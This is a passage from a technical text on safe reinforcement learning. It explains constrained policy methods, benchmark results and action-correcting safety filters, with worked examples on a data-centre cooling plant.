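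*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost, because the multiplier $\lambda$ can change quickly and a critic of the combined score would soon be out of date. It also divides the combined score by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not change the policy too much at once.

Because the duality gap is zero, a suitable multiplier exists. To prove that this method finds it, researchers have assumed that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

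### Why the cost overshoots

The two-action machine shows what goes wrong. Its policy picks the fast action with probability $p$, at an average cost of $2p$, and the limit is 1. Suppose $K = 1$ and training starts with $p = 0$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ of 0. Each update changes $p$ by $0.1 \times (3-\lambda)$, keeping it between 0 and 1, so the fast action becomes more likely whenever $\lambda$ is below 3.

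| Round | Cost of the policy | Multiplier after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 5.23 |
| 13 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 17 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 3.03 |

The cost passes the limit in round 3, but the policy uses only the fast action until round 7, when the multiplier gets above 3. By round 10 the cost is almost back at the limit, but the multiplier is at its highest because it is a running total of the earlier excess. The policy therefore keeps moving away from the fast action until it stops using it. The multiplier then falls well below 3, and the cycle repeats about every 14 rounds.

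In this simple example the swings never die out. Curved reward and cost functions can damp them, but Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. In their plots the multiplier peaked about a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Badly tuned integral controllers, which respond only to accumulated error, show the same pattern. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the multiplier method "a post-violation remedial approach" in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, because the penalty grows only after the policy has broken the limit.

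### Feedback control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues' remedy comes from the same engineering tradition. A PID controller, a very common type of industrial controller, responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Applied to the multiplier, it gives

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

where $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the present excess, $I$ is the running total of past excesses (never below 0), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last round, or 0 if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to 0 gives the ordinary method.

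Suppose the two-action machine uses $K_P = 2$, $K_I = 1$ and no third term. The cost peaks at 1.83 in round 5, drops below the limit in round 10, and then stays between 0.86 and 1.03. The proportional term makes the multiplier respond as soon as the excess starts to shrink, so it does not keep penalizing the policy for old violations. The policy still spends seven rounds over the limit in the first swing, one fewer than with the ordinary method.

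The derivative term can act before the limit is broken. Between rounds 1 and 2 the cost rises from 0 to 0.6, which is still allowed. With $K_D = 5$, the multiplier in round 2 would be $5 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.4 = 2.2$ instead of 0. The chance of the fast action would then rise from 0.3 to 0.38 instead of 0.6. Real cost estimates are noisy, so Stooke and colleagues smooth them before using these two terms.

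"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" tested its method on Safety Gym robots and added up the cost above the limit over all of training. The proportional term reduced this total over a wide range of the integral gain $K_I$. Without the proportional term, a large $K_I$ also removed the cost oscillations, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In one task, adding the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

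The right settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times as large, the multiplier has to be ten times as large too. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. With this correction, multiplying or dividing the rewards by ten barely changed training.

### Limiting how far each policy can move

The multiplier method finds out what a policy costs by running it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it. Their method, CPO, estimates it from data that the current policy $\pi_k$ has already collected:

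$$J_C(\pi) \approx J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]$$

Here $A_C$, the cost advantage, is how much more future cost an action brings than the current policy's average in the same state. The estimate averages $A_C$ over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would take there. It goes wrong if the new policy visits different states, so CPO only considers policies close to the current one. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and keeps the average distance below a small number $\delta$. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

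If the estimate for the new policy is within the limit $d$, Achiam and colleagues prove that its true cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose for tasks with a long horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows a cost 140 above the limit. Getting that down to 1 would take a $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller, and learning would be extremely slow. The theory does offer an update that never breaks the limit, but Achiam and colleagues set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice.

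The program carries out an approximation:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates its cost, and how each of the network's parameters affects reward and cost.
2. It treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the parameters, and solves for the step that gains the most reward within both the cost limit and the trust region. This also produces a new multiplier, calculated from scratch each time.
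3. If no step in the trust region would meet the limit, it takes a recovery step, which only lowers the cost.
4. It checks the proposed step against the collected data and shortens it until the estimates meet the limit.

The linear approximations, limited samples and approximate matrix calculations add errors that the bound does not include. These errors sometimes push the policy over the limit, so the method needs the recovery step. For extra margin, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state. They retrain the model that makes this prediction every round.

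The tests of CPO used simulated robots that had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit throughout training, while the multiplier method overshot or undershot it. A four-legged robot trained with multipliers roughly respected the limit until about round 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but greatly reduced its reward.

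### Safety Gym

Two years later, a larger comparison reversed this result. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built Safety Gym at OpenAI as a common set of tests for the field. A simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The robot is a point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged walker. Each combination of robot and task type comes with two levels of clutter, which makes 18 tasks. The clutter includes danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects, and its layout changes with every run so that a robot cannot memorise a safe route.

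Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit is an average cost of 25 per run. The point and the car trained for 10 million steps and the walker for 100 million. The table shows results averaged over all 18 tasks, as a fraction of PPO's results with no limit. PPO and TRPO are standard learners, and CPO is based on TRPO.

| Method | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
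|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier methods ended close to the limit, while CPO stayed well above it on almost every task. On the walking robot, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO trained without one. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the model that predicts unsafe states. The multiplier methods gave up reward to stay near the limit, especially on the walking robot, where PPO with a multiplier earned none.

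The last column matters most for learning on a real machine. Even the multiplier methods had about a quarter of the unconstrained learner's cost during training, and the limit was loose. A point robot that met it exactly would have 25 unsafe steps in each of 10,000 runs, or 250,000 in all, and the walker would have 2.5 million.

Ray and colleagues write that learners of this kind, which use only fresh experience and have no model of their surroundings, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Their only information about where the danger lies is the cost signal, which is zero until they reach the danger.

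Researchers have since moved to *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls the modern successor to Safety Gym. The benchmark also includes tests in which walking robots must keep to a speed limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses it to compare a new method with ten existing ones, including CPO and several multiplier methods, and sets the cost limit to zero for all ten. A zero limit causes trouble for the ordinary multiplier method. Costs cannot be negative, so $J_C - d$ is never negative and the multiplier can never fall, even if a few early accidents have pushed it too high.

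### Critics that underestimate danger

A policy trained on logs to keep its cost low favours actions whose cost its critic underestimates, and the same happens in online training.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critic's cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 real runs of the same policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low in both CPO and the feedback-controlled multiplier method. They argue that this explains many of the violations during training, because dangerous actions with high rewards look safe enough to try.

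Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states from the previous round and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them:

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}$$

The sum covers the ten most similar states in the memory, $\ell_i$ is the distance to each in a compressed description of the state, and $\xi$ is 0.001. The extra cost is about 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, and about 0.1 if they are all at a distance of 1. The program then rescales these values. A further weight shrinks when the critic starts to overestimate the cost and grows when it underestimates, so that the correction does not make the policy more cautious than necessary.

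The experiments covered eight simulated tasks, with 10 million training steps each and a cost limit of 25. MICE went over the limit much less than earlier methods and earned similar or better reward. On the four tasks with a speed limit, its average cost stayed under 25 throughout training. MICE's memory of particular states seems to matter, since adding the same fixed amount to every cost estimate worked worse, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

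MICE resembles the fear model of Lipton and colleagues and also needs unsafe states before it can begin. Gao and colleagues suggest filling its memory from existing datasets when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, as in driving. But the logs of a well-run plant contain few unsafe states, so a memory built from them would be nearly empty.

A safer policy also makes the critic harder to train, because it produces fewer violations to learn from. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied estimates of the states from which a policy can still avoid a violation. They proved that the bound on the estimation error grows as violations become a smaller share of the data.

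### Approaching the limit in steps

Training often starts with a randomly initialised policy that is already over the limit. CPO's recovery step then ignores reward until the cost comes down. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty with a trust region to address policies that break the limit because of a poor start or approximation errors.

In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) move gradually toward a policy within the cost limit by repeating two steps. The first step finds a somewhat safer policy without requiring it to fit into a neural network, which makes the problem easier to solve. The second trains the network to copy that policy. They prove that the first step always moves closer to the set of policies that meet the limits, and that methods of this kind converge to that set.

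If each round removed a fifth of the excess, for example, a policy that started 40 units over the limit would still be about 4 units over after ten rounds. The proof therefore covers safety after convergence but not during learning. Mattick and colleagues report that reducing the excess gradually makes training more stable, especially in the early stages, when the policy has learned little about where the limits lie. Even the simplest version matched or outperformed highly tuned competing methods.

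### Keeping every policy inside the limit

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, whose final version appeared in 2025, set out to keep every policy within the limit during training. They use a logarithmic barrier, a standard tool in optimisation. With one cost limit, the learner maximises

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta\,\log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big)$$

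where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the score gets worse before any violation happens. In each update, the cost has a weight of

$$\frac{\eta}{d - J_C(\pi)}$$

This acts as a multiplier that depends on the remaining slack (the distance to the limit) instead of on past violations.

On the two-action machine with $\eta = 0.3$, the weight is 0.3 when the policy uses only the slow action, 0.6 when the cost is 0.5, and 3 when the cost is 0.9. The correct weight is 3, so the policy settles at a cost of 0.9. It earns 6.7 instead of the best possible 7 because it stays clear of the limit. With $\eta = 0.03$, it would settle at a cost of 0.99 and earn 6.97, but with almost no room for error.

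The barrier works only if the steps are small enough. With the step size from the earlier trace, the chance of the fast action would go from 0 to 0.27 and then to 0.505, and the cost would be slightly over the limit in the third round. The logarithm is undefined above the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour describe choosing the step size as the main challenge.

The learner also has to estimate how far the policy's expected cost is below the limit, and it can only do this from runs of the current policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs between −1 and 1 at each step, their error bound requires about 7.4 million runs to estimate the average discounted total cost to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst case, and real costs usually vary less, but the need for many runs helps explain why learning is slow when a policy is near its limit.

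Ni and Kamgarpour compare seven methods with mathematical guarantees. Four guarantee that the violation averaged over training will be small, and a fifth guarantees that it will be zero. A guarantee about the average still allows swings like those in the earlier trace, where the cost averages exactly 1 over a full cycle but the policy is over the limit about half the time. The sixth method guarantees only that the last policy is safe, while the seventh, the barrier method, guarantees that, with high probability, every policy is safe.

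The barrier method needs more data. Halving the error in the final policy's reward takes about 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 times for the method that averages to zero. The proof also assumes that the policy network is flexible enough and that training starts from a policy within the limit, called a safe seed. Stooke and colleagues had already listed the need for a safe seed as a weakness of barrier methods, along with noisy cost estimates and a final policy that falls short of the best.

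*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) makes a similar claim for a different method. It replaces each proposed network update with the nearest one that keeps the policy safe. If the initial policy is safe and such an update exists at every step, every later policy is also safe. In a small control task, the method consistently rejected unsafe updates suggested by a malicious teacher.

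### What training costs on a real machine

Many comparisons report only the final policy's reward and cost, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out. *Saute RL* (2022), which adds the remaining safety budget to what the policy observes so that it can take into account how much cost it may still incur, also reports results from training on a simulated car driving to goals. The table shows the cost per run during training, with the levels that the worst 10 per cent and the worst 1 per cent of runs reached.

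| Method | Task score | Average cost | Worst 10% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier with feedback control | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier with a limit on the worst runs | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the ordinary multiplier reduced the average cost of training by only about 16 per cent. Feedback control reduced it by 31 per cent, but its worst runs were worse than those of the learner with no limit. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between the two multiplier methods even after a lot of tuning, which conflicts with Stooke and colleagues' results. It used a proportional setting of 0.1, weaker than the 0.25 and 1 in Stooke and colleagues' main experiments, which may explain part of the disagreement. Sauté's training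 was far safer, with a slightly lower task score, but its average cost of 0.22 per run still adds up to about 220 units over 1,000 runs.

A cooling plant that takes a reading every five minutes would need 95 years to collect the 10 million steps that the point robot had in Safety Gym. If it met the same cost limit throughout, it would spend about two years and four months in violation. Nobody would train a plant this way, so the usual proposal is to let the violations happen in a simulator.

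Training in a simulator is a good answer where the simulator is accurate. Ray and colleagues accept it for the successes reinforcement learning had achieved by then, but expect it to fail for systems that involve people or are very complex, because these are hard to simulate well enough. A policy that keeps learning after deployment also no longer has the simulator's protection.

Some recent work uses the simulator to prepare for careful learning on the real system. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, let a program train freely on a range of practice tasks, then aim to keep it within its limits while it learns the real task from as little data as possible. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or from logs, and proves that learning on the real system respects the limits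 throughout with high probability, under standard assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves. Violations should then occur only in the simulator or the old data, as long as the cautious policy is safe on the real system.

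## Checking and correcting each action before it is carried out

Constrained training corrects a policy after it has gone over a limit. Engineers can also put a separate program between the policy and the machine to check each proposed action and change any unsafe one before it takes effect. BCOOLER's filter did this for a list of candidate settings. Many learners instead propose a single action from a continuous range, so if that action is unsafe, the program has to find a safe substitute.

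### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, set out to build a learner that never breaks a limit, even on its first day. Two of them, Todd Hester and Cosmin Paduraru, later worked on the 2019 list of obstacles and on BCOOLER respectively. Their method needs records of single steps, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. From these, a small neural network learns how far each setting moves a safety reading such as a temperature:

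$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Here $c(s)$ is the present reading, $c(s')$ is the next one, and $a$ is the list of settings in the action. The network outputs $g(s)$, a list with one sensitivity per setting. The product $g(s)^\top a$ multiplies each setting by its sensitivity and adds up the results. Training adjusts the network to bring its predicted readings as close as possible to the recorded ones. In any one state the prediction is linear in the action, but the sensitivities can change with the state, so the same cut in fan speed can change the predicted reading more on a busy afternoon than at night.

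Dalal and colleagues point out that the method does not require a mathematical description of the old controller, which few plants could provide.

### The smallest change that meets the limit

The trained model becomes a last layer on top of the policy. When the policy proposes an action $\mu$, the layer looks for the closest action whose predicted reading is at or below the limit $C$:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-\mu\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s) + g^\top a \le C$$

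If the proposal already meets the limit, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, add the limit to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L = \tfrac12\|a-\mu\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(c(s) + g^\top a - C\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero, so $a - \mu + \lambda g = 0$ and

$$a^* = \mu - \lambda g$$

Substituting this into $c(s) + g^\top a = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

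$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g^\top\mu - C}{g^\top g}\right)$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. Constrained training builds up its multiplier over many rounds, but the layer calculates a new one for each action, in about three lines of code.

In the server hall example, the temperature reading is 26°C and the limit is 27°C. The action has two parts, a cut in fan speed and a cut in valve opening, both in units of 10 percentage points. The sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.6, and the policy proposes (2, 1).

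1. The predicted reading is $26 + 0.8\times2 + 0.6\times1 = 28.2$, which is 1.2 over the limit.
2. The denominator is $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so $\lambda = 1.2$.
3. The corrected action is $(2 - 1.2\times0.8,\ 1 - 1.2\times0.6) = (1.04,\ 0.28)$.

The corrected action cuts fan speed by about 10 points instead of 20 and valve opening by about 3 instead of 10, which gives a predicted temperature of exactly 27°C. If the true sensitivities were a quarter higher, at 1 and 0.75, the same action would bring the hall to 27.25°C. The layer therefore needs a limit somewhat below the real one. Dalal and colleagues used such a margin in their experiments, mainly to allow for inertia.

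### The experiment

The layer was tested on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the learner moves a ball, in one dimension or three, to follow a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. In the other two, it steers a spaceship to a fixed target, along a corridor or across a diamond-shaped arena. A run ends if the ball leaves its box or the spaceship touches a wall.

For each task, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes (runs) of random actions and trained the sensitivity network on them. They then attached the layer to a standard learner and ran the training ten times, each from a different random seed, with a test episode after each training episode. With the layer, no test episode ended in a violation for any task or seed.

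For comparison, the researchers trained the same learner without the layer and penalised it for coming close to a boundary. The ball's box and the corridor were 1 unit wide, and the researchers tried six margins from 0.08 to 0.23. At every margin, many test episodes ended in violations. The best margin differed from task to task, with no clear pattern.

The layer also improved learning. On the ball tasks, the penalised learner did better than one with no protection, but the learner with the layer earned more reward and learned faster than both. On the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the layer learned to reach the target, which is the only place the spaceship earns a reward. The others kept hitting walls before they could find it.

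The comparison gives the layer an advantage because the penalised learner had no pretraining data. Pretraining episodes ended when the object crossed a boundary, so their random actions could cause violations before the count began. Dalal and colleagues compare ending an episode this way to a plant where a fallback controller takes over at a temperature below the real limit. Their penalised learner also used a fixed penalty, which is weaker than the adjustable multipliers of constrained training.

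### Where the assumptions fail

The formula is exact only if at most one limit matters at a time. This is usually true for a ball in a box, since one wall is the closest, but it may not be true in the server hall. Suppose a second sensor reads 26.9°C and depends only on the valve, with a sensitivity of 1. The proposal (2, 1) would take it to 27.9°C, which gives a multiplier of 0.9. The layer applies only the larger multiplier, 1.2. The corrected action still cuts the valve by 0.28, which takes the second sensor to 27.18°C, above the 27°C limit. A general optimisation program would find the action (1.175, 0.1), which brings both sensors to exactly 27°C. BCOOLER had 24 limits on readings, so a cooling plant would probably need such a program, which is slower and harder to build into a policy network.

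A second assumption is that an action's effect shows up within a step or so. Suppose a cut in cooling warms the hall by 0.3°C in the first five minutes and by 2°C over half an hour. At 26°C the layer would allow it, since the next reading would be only 26.3°C. By the time the predicted temperature reaches the limit, most of the heat is already on its way, and extra cooling also takes time to work. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the layer can't handle long-term effects in some systems, but argue that in cooling systems and robot arms a limit set with some slack leaves enough time to react.

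The third assumption is that the training data come from random actions, which let the network learn what each setting does on its own. Real logs seldom allow this. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed for a whole episode in their tests, the network predicted the readings more accurately, but the safety layer built on it performed worse. As with BCOOLER's early models, low prediction error was a poor guide to performance, and how exploratory the data were mattered more. Dalal and colleagues left pretraining on data typical of real plants for future work.

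### Correction with a physical model

*Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) pretrained on ordinary logs from a conventional controller in a simulated data centre. A neural network trained on random actions predicted the hall's temperature to within 0.5°C on average. The same network needed examples of overheating to predict it, and did much worse when trained on the conventional controller's logs or on random actions restricted to stay just inside the limit.

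They replaced the network with the physics of the hall. Once the temperature settles, it follows

$$T = T_{\text{in}} + k\,\frac{P}{f}$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the temperature of the supplied air, $P$ is the power the servers draw, $f$ is the airflow and $k$ is a constant. Only $k$ has to come from data, so safe logs are enough. The formula also predicts what happens outside the logged range. If the supply air is at 18°C and the hall is at 28°C at full airflow, cutting the airflow to 70 per cent brings the hall to about 32.3°C. A straight line fitted near full airflow predicts 31°C, and with a limit of 32°C it would allow the cut.

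Wang and colleagues compared several methods over the first 50 days of learning, with one decision every 15 minutes. The counts marked "about" are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Method | Violations in 50 days | A quarter of violations exceeded the limit by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | about 500 | 14.5°C |
| Fallback controller after each violation | about 360 | 7.6°C |
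| Correction with a linear model | about 500 | 2.3°C |
| Correction with the settled-temperature formula | about 450 | 1.5°C |
| Correction with a formula for changing temperatures | 5 | 0.8°C |

The linear correction follows the same approach as the safety layer, which had no violations in its original tests. Here, the correction exceeded the limit about as often as the penalty did, but by much less. The fallback did badly partly because it started only after the limit had been passed, so an earlier trigger would probably have helped.

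The best method had an advantage, since the simulator uses the same heat equation as the corrector. In a harder test, the load came from the records of 4,000 real servers and could change between decisions. The penalised learner broke the limit 3,446 times and the best corrector 42 times. A version of the corrector that assumed server power would rise as fast as it ever had in the records broke the limit 18 times.

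Real halls also have hot and cold spots. To account for these, Wang and colleagues built a fast approximation of a detailed airflow simulation from 96 simulated cases. In that simulation, their more accurate version almost always kept the temperature difference between the hot and cold aisles within its limit. They still consider it difficult to guarantee that no violations occur, because server load is unpredictable. They suggest a standby cooling unit that blows cold air into the hot zone when the temperature gets too close to the limit.

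### Shields built from formal rules

A model that predicts only the next reading cannot rule out an action that makes a violation unavoidable ten steps later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Their shield is a program that forbids actions that would make a later violation unavoidable.

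The designers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Its valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The designers also give a rough description of the tank: each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out.

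A program then treats the problem as a game in which the shield chooses an action and an opponent chooses the worst response that the description allows. The program finds every situation from which the shield can follow the rules forever, and the finished shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set. For the tank, the game has 602 situations.

Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres can flow in during that time, so the shield forbids opening it above level 93. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for at least three seconds, in which time 3 litres can drain, so the shield forbids closing it below level 4. The shield needs no data on how often the worst case occurs, but its guarantee no longer holds if inflow ever exceeds 2 litres a second.

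Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield enforced rules about when a submarine may surface without changing the score.

Shields are hard to scale up because the work of building one grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and comparison of methods with hard guarantees. BCOOLER's 50 readings would have $10^{50}$ combinations even if each were split into only ten levels, so its designers would have to leave most of the readings out of the description.

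### Barrier functions

For continuous quantities such as temperature and speed, control engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a number $h$ that is positive while the system is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. The rule is that $h$ may shrink only in proportion to its present size. In discrete steps this is

$$h(s') \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s)$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. In the server hall, let $h$ be 27 minus the temperature and let $\kappa$ be 0.5. At 26°C the hall may warm by at most 0.5°C in one step, and at 26.5°C by at most 0.25°C, so it approaches 27°C ever more slowly and never passes it.

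For the earlier proposal (2, 1), the rule lowers the ceiling for the next reading from 27 to 26.5°C. The multiplier becomes 1.7 and the corrected action (0.64, −0.02). The fans slow by about 6 points instead of 10, and the valve opens very slightly instead of closing.

Finding a suitable $h$ is difficult. For a car approaching a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, provided that the engineers know how hard the car can brake. Distance alone does not work because the car needs room to brake. Krasowski and colleagues add that a barrier function is hard to find when obstacles move, and that the usual efficient calculation requires a model in which the action enters linearly.

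### Keeping an escape plan

A predictive filter searches for a way out before it accepts an action. In the version that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the filter repeats these steps:

1. It looks for the action closest to the proposal from which a later sequence of actions leads to a safe region, without breaking a limit on the way. In that region a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.
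2. If it finds one, it executes the action and stores the rest of the sequence.
3. If it finds none, it follows the sequence stored earlier until it reaches the safe region or the search succeeds again.

Suppose running the fans slowly for five minutes warms the hall by 0.5°C, and the air warms by another 0.4°C after the fans return to full speed before it starts to cool. At 26°C the filter can allow slow fans, since the peak would be 26.9°C. At 26.2°C the peak would be 27.1°C, so the fans have to speed up now.

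Model predictive shielding, a simpler related method, checks whether a fixed backup policy could still recover after the proposed action, and runs the backup if not. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews this method and two others that rely on a backup controller, and compares them within a common framework. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a learned model to rank candidate actions, a separate shield for each type of robot to check them, and a series of fallbacks for when a check fails.

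These filters work only if there is a controller that can recover. If engineers have none, a program can learn a recovery policy, whose only task is to get away from danger. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* trained one for a simulated car that had to either reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. The paper compared two ways to decide when the recovery policy should take over. The first uses a neural network to predict whether the car can still recover. The second simulates the proposed action followed by the recovery policy and checks that the car stops without a violation.

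With the simulated check, the learner committed no violations in either task over five repeats. With the network's check it committed some, because the network's estimates contain errors, but fewer than CPO (the trust-region method) or an ordinary learner whose runs ended at each violation. Both filtered learners earned at least as much reward as the ordinary one. CPO earned much less in the same number of steps, and on the goal task it caught up only after much longer training.

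The record of no violations depends on testing in a simulator, where the filter could predict exactly what the car would do. The recovery policy also had to learn in the simulator before the count of violations began, presumably with many failures.

### What the designers have to supply

Each corrector replaces trial and error with some kind of prior knowledge:

| Corrector | What it needs in advance | A typical failure |
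|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | Records of varied actions | Delayed effects, or several limits at once |
| Physics-guided correction | The equations, and logs to fit a few constants | Hot spots or load changes that the equations omit |
| Shield | Formal rules and a worst-case description of the system | Too many states, or behaviour outside the description |
| Barrier function | A model and a suitable function $h$ | Moving obstacles, or less braking power than expected |
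| Predictive filter | A model, a safe region and a controller for it | Slow calculation or an inaccurate model |
| Learned recovery policy | A simulator where failure is harmless | Recovery that works only in the simulator |

A cooling plant with ordinary logs and no simulator could probably use only the physics-guided correction. Every method also requires someone to specify the limits it must enforce. None of them would protect the batteries in the unmonitored corner of the server hall.

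Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, count projection, shielding and safety layers among the methods that guarantee hard limits. But they warn that methods that meet a limit in theory may break it on a real grid, because simulators differ from the grid and renewable supply and demand are uncertain. They find few tests on real systems, most of them in low-risk settings such as managing a building's energy.

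### Lost reward

A corrector that blocks safe actions reduces reward. In Wang and colleagues' test with real server loads, the most cautious corrector cut the data centre's power use by 25.7 per cent compared with the conventional controller, with 18 violations. The penalised learner cut it by about 28 per cent, but with 3,446 violations.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not reduce reward in the long run. A perfect filter steps in only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the learner can still find the best one. The theorem assumes that training starts inside this set and that the system does not change. Real filters are stricter because engineers add margins for what they do not know, and the theorem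 does not cover the reward lost to those margins.

How a corrector replaces unsafe actions also affects the learner's performance. Krasowski and colleagues compared three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds. They tested replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one, moving it to the closest safe one, and offering the learner only safe actions from the start. All three methods prevented every violation. Random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened the least. This may be because moving actions to the closest safe one makes the learner repeatedly try the edge of the safe range, while random replacement spreads its trials over the whole range.

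### A policy that depends on its corrector

A learner whose actions are corrected may not find out how unsafe its proposals are. In the server hall, the layer turns both (2, 1) and (2.64, 1.48) into (1.04, 0.28), and does the same to every other proposal beyond the limit on the line through these points. All these proposals lead to the same result and earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer a less extreme one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

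They compare two ways of training with a corrector. One treats the corrector as part of the environment, so the critic has to learn its effect from experience. Beyond the limit, an accurate critic becomes flat in the direction of the correction. The other makes the corrector the last layer of the policy, as Dalal and colleagues did, and passes the training signal back through it. The part of the signal that points along the correction then disappears:

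$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \mu} = I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $g$ gives zero. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which would pass the signal back unchanged.

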